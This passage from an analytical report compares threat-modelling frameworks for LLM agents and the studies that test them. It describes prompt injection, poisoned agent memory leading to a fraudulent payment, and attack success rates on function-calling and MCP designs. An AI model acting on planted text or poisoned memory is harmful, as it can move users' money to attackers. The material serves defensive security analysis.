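Two approaches complement each other when each helps answer a question that the other doesn't. The three interfaces and the operating cycle work well together, for example, because the firm can know that the false account came from a web page without knowing whether to check it on day 1 or in week 5. STRIDE and a layered model are also a useful pair. The firm can use STRIDE to identify the harm, a payment that an outsider had no right to cause, and the layers to help decide whether the rule against it belongs in the memory system or the payment tool.

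Other combinations mostly repeat the same finding under different names. OWASP, ATLAS and Chu's model each have a category for poisoned memory, so a firm that used all three would list one false note three times, with similar advice each time, without making its assistant any safer.

Relabelling can also lose information. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) redefines each STRIDE category for AI. Elevation of privilege becomes "alignment bypass", which means getting past a model's safety training. The assistant breaks no safety rule in the payment fraud, so the new definition excludes the fraud from the STRIDE category that described it best.

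*Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2025) presents a layered framework and checks it by matching its layers to ATLAS tactics. This matching can show that every tactic has a place in the framework, but not that the controls would stop an attack. Bandara and colleagues compare ASTRIDE with other tools by listing features, such as the use of models that read diagrams. Those features are ASTRIDE's own design choices, so the comparison was likely to favour it.

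A mapping of risks to standard labels is more informative when it also includes severity. Moia and colleagues give each risk a STRIDE category, an OWASP category where one exists, and a severity score for a particular scenario. Their score for wasting a model's tokens rose when the scenario changed from an attacker who needed high privileges to one who needed none. A firm might therefore change the priority it gives this risk even though the label stayed the same.

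Sources also disagree about what ATLAS offers. MITRE lists countermeasures, as it did in the OpenClaw investigation, but they are general, and the firm still has to decide how to implement them. According to the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), ATLAS prescribes no controls, so organisations must combine it with other frameworks. The report's other criticism, that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones, is a stronger reason to add a second approach.

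A firm that relies on a catalogue of attackers' techniques could also overlook accidents, which are a well-documented source of damage. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents. In 92 of them nobody supplied a malicious trigger, and 87 of those 92 caused real harm, compared with only 3 of the 86 research demonstrations. The registry contains only events that someone made public, so these figures don't show how often agents fail.

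### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues tried to compare frameworks quantitatively. They first asked an AI model to look for threats that arise when several agents work together, using an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems. They then organised the reviewed results into 193 items in nine categories.

They then scored 16 frameworks on every item, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific countermeasure. They count an item as covered if the framework scores at least 2. The table shows the four highest totals and the lowest, with the share of items on which each framework scored 3.

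| Framework | Items covered | Items scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| CDAO toolkit for generative AI, from the US Department of Defense | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat list with matching defences for agents | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| Responsible AI guidelines from the US Defense Innovation Unit | 6.2% | 0% |

The ranking depends heavily on treating moderate guidance as coverage. If only direct countermeasures counted, OWASP would still lead, but with less than 15 percent, and ATLAS would rise from fourth place to second. The second column of figures is probably more relevant to a firm that has to build something. An instruction to manage the risk of poisoned data might earn a 2, but the furniture maker's IT department still wouldn't know from it what to change.

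The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, the tendency of a model to behave differently when given the same input, averaging 1.231. The next lowest averages were 1.340 for data leakage and 1.369 for the exploitation of trust between agents. Even the highest average, 1.578 for memory poisoning, was below moderate guidance.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared frameworks by phase. OWASP had the highest average in design, 2.054. The CDAO toolkit had the highest in development, 1.929, and in operation, where its 1.651 was barely above OWASP's 1.642. But these phases are just groups of the nine categories, and some of the grouping is odd. Memory poisoning counts as a development threat, although the payment fraud poisoned the memory of an assistant already in operation.

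The abstract's claim that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category can't be true under the paper's own definition of coverage. OWASP covers 126 of the 193 items, or 65.3 percent. If it covered at most half of the items in each category, it would cover at most 95, or 49 percent. OWASP also averages 2.12 on memory poisoning, and on a scale from 1 to 3 an average above 2 requires more than half of the items to score at least 2.

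The abstract's claim may be a garbled version of a different one in the paper's captions, that no category gets meaningful coverage from most of the frameworks. That could be true, but the averages don't prove it. If nine of the 16 frameworks gave moderate guidance on every item in a category and the other seven gave minimal guidance, most would cover it, yet the average would be only 1.56, slightly below the score for memory poisoning.

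The list may also include unlikely threats and omit real ones, because only one specialist took part in the first review of the AI model's proposals. The account of the scoring doesn't identify the scorers or report whether two people would have given the same scores. A framework can lose marks for ignoring matters its readers may have no control over, such as how a data centre divides its graphics processors among agents.

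OWASP's total of 65.3 percent is for a set of five documents, including a threat-modelling guide based on MAESTRO, not just the ten-item list. Nguyen and colleagues describe the spring 2025 release of ATLAS, which has 14 tactics. MITRE has since added many techniques for agents, so the ATLAS total of 52.8 percent probably understates the current version's coverage.

### Two ways to connect tools

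Scores like these measure the contents of documents, but Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) attacked working agents in *Bridging AI and Software Security*. They defined nine threats and gave each a category from STRIDE and one from ATFAA, the threat list in ATFAA-SHIELD. They then ran 3,250 attack scenarios on seven language models, with tools from finance and healthcare.

The comparison covers two designs. In function calling, the agent's own program defines and runs the tools. With MCP, separate servers run them. The table gives the attack success rates.

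| Attacks | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| On the model, through planted or typed text | 59% | 68.28% |
| On the surrounding software, such as altered tool parameters | 87.98% | 57% |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.59% |

MCP did better overall, but the result depends on the mix of attacks, since function calling was safer against prompt injection and MCP was safer against software attacks. Based on the published rates, function calling would be safer overall if attacks on the model made up more than about 77 percent of the total. The furniture maker, whose assistant reads strangers' emails all day, might face such a mix.

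The joint classification shows how STRIDE and an agent-specific scheme such as ATFAA can complement each other. Hijacked instructions and poisoned memory get the same STRIDE labels, tampering and information disclosure, but ATFAA separates them. ATFAA puts altered tool definitions and abused tools in one category, while STRIDE marks only the altered definitions as tampering. The STRIDE labels don't fit every case, since the payment fraud is a clear example of poisoned memory but discloses no secrets.

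Some of the results for chained attacks, which pass through several parts of an agent, are hard to reconcile with the study's own formula. The longest chains succeeded 91 to 96 percent of the time, and in one set-up success rose from 35 percent for one step to 95 percent for five. But the formula multiplies the success probabilities of the steps, so a five-step chain can't succeed more often than its first step. Gasmi and colleagues attribute the rise to damage that accumulates along the chain, which could make later steps easier but not the first.

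The paper's rates for simple attacks are also inconsistent. One part gives 56 percent for function calling and 60 percent for MCP, and another gives 45.3 and 38.7 percent. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and the tests used default settings without extra protection, so current products may perform quite differently.

The study also can't show whether STRIDE or ATFAA is the better starting point, because Gasmi and colleagues used one combined classification throughout and varied the agent's design. To compare the two, they would have had to give each classification to a different group of analysts and see what each group found.

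### Whether one approach finds more real flaws

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the approaches on the same system. It applies three methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports, partly with language models. One method is based on STRIDE. Another, ADMIn, starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs. The third, ThreatFinderAI, is a software tool that draws on ATLAS and an OWASP catalogue of AI threats.

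The researchers compared the methods against OWASP's list of ten risk categories for language model applications, nine of which applied to the system. The STRIDE-based method found three of the nine and missed prompt injection, although the system reads email from outsiders. The other two methods found the same three and prompt injection. All three methods missed supply-chain vulnerabilities, even though the company buys its language models from an outside provider. They also missed the danger of giving an agent too much freedom to act.

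This is useful evidence that a method without an explicit entry for prompt injection can miss it. It is weaker evidence about real flaws, because nobody attacked the system to test which threats would work. The measure also favours methods that use OWASP's own material. Seven of the company's developers rated ThreatFinderAI highest, but they had only read a report on the three methods, not used them.

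Experiments on ordinary software give little reason to expect one approach to clearly outperform the others. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), one industrial team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE, a variant meant to reduce the number of threats. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats, but about half lacked enough detail to judge, and only 12 were correct. The eSTRIDE team documented 13, all correct.

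Other comparisons were similarly close. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes an experiment that found no significant difference between two ways of applying STRIDE. It also describes an experiment in which attack trees (diagrams of the steps that lead to an attacker's goal) produced more threats than another method, but the difference was not significant. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) cites a replication in which two methods produced threats and controls of statistically equivalent quality. Mbaka and Tuma conclude from earlier inconclusive results that practitioners have little evidence for choosing a technique (*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, 2022).

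Claims for newer approaches have less evidence behind them. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors networks and argues that STRIDE and OWASP's list can't follow a threat through memory, planning and tools. It takes this point from earlier literature and offers no measurements to support it. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz report that the success rate of attacks on a test chatbot fell from 80 percent to 15 percent after they used STRIDE-AI. But their changes were to clean retrieved documents and put markers around them, which an analyst could have chosen after using almost any of these approaches. They tested only one chatbot and didn't compare STRIDE-AI with another method.

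None of these studies shows that one approach finds more real flaws in LLM agents than another. A fair test would give the same agent to several teams of similar skill, each using a different approach. Independent testers would then attack the agent to see which predicted flaws were real and which flaws every team had missed.

The incident registry could supply cases for such a test. All 451 of its records that concern software agents have at least one OWASP label, which shows that the ten categories are broad. But the researchers already knew what had happened when they chose the labels, so this doesn't show that a team using the list would have predicted the incidents.

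### Choosing and combining approaches

Without evidence that one approach finds more than the others, a firm can choose based on the decision it has to make and the skills it has. OWASP's list suits a small team that doesn't know how agents fail. ATLAS is more useful to a company with security staff who can rehearse attacks. Batzolis and colleagues regard it as a tool for hunting threats, not for assigning duties across a lifecycle. A layered model is worth the effort when different teams run the memory, tools and servers, because each control then needs an owner.

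Lasting memory is a reason to trace attack paths, whatever categories the firm uses. In Schneider's procedure, the analyst starts with concrete scenarios, following malicious content from its entry point to the harm. The analyst then turns the most serious scenarios into attack trees and labels each step with an OWASP risk to find possible controls. Finally, the analyst uses MAESTRO's seven layers to check for parts of the system that the scenarios missed. The order is sensible, although Schneider bases it on consulting experience, not a controlled comparison.

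The furniture maker could do a smaller version, starting with the most dangerous action, a payment. Text reaches the assistant from seven sources, so the firm would have seven direct paths to trace, plus those that pass through memory. On each path, the IT department would look for the last point where a check could stop a false account number. That point is always the payment tool, so a rule that allows payments only to accounts on the finance department's list would cover every path.

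The department could then try a second approach to see whether it leads to a different control. When it considered repudiation, one of STRIDE's six threats, it would notice that the logs don't record which page the bank details came from. Saving the source with each note would fix that. Chu's memory layer would lead to the same control, so adding it would only describe the same gap in different terms.
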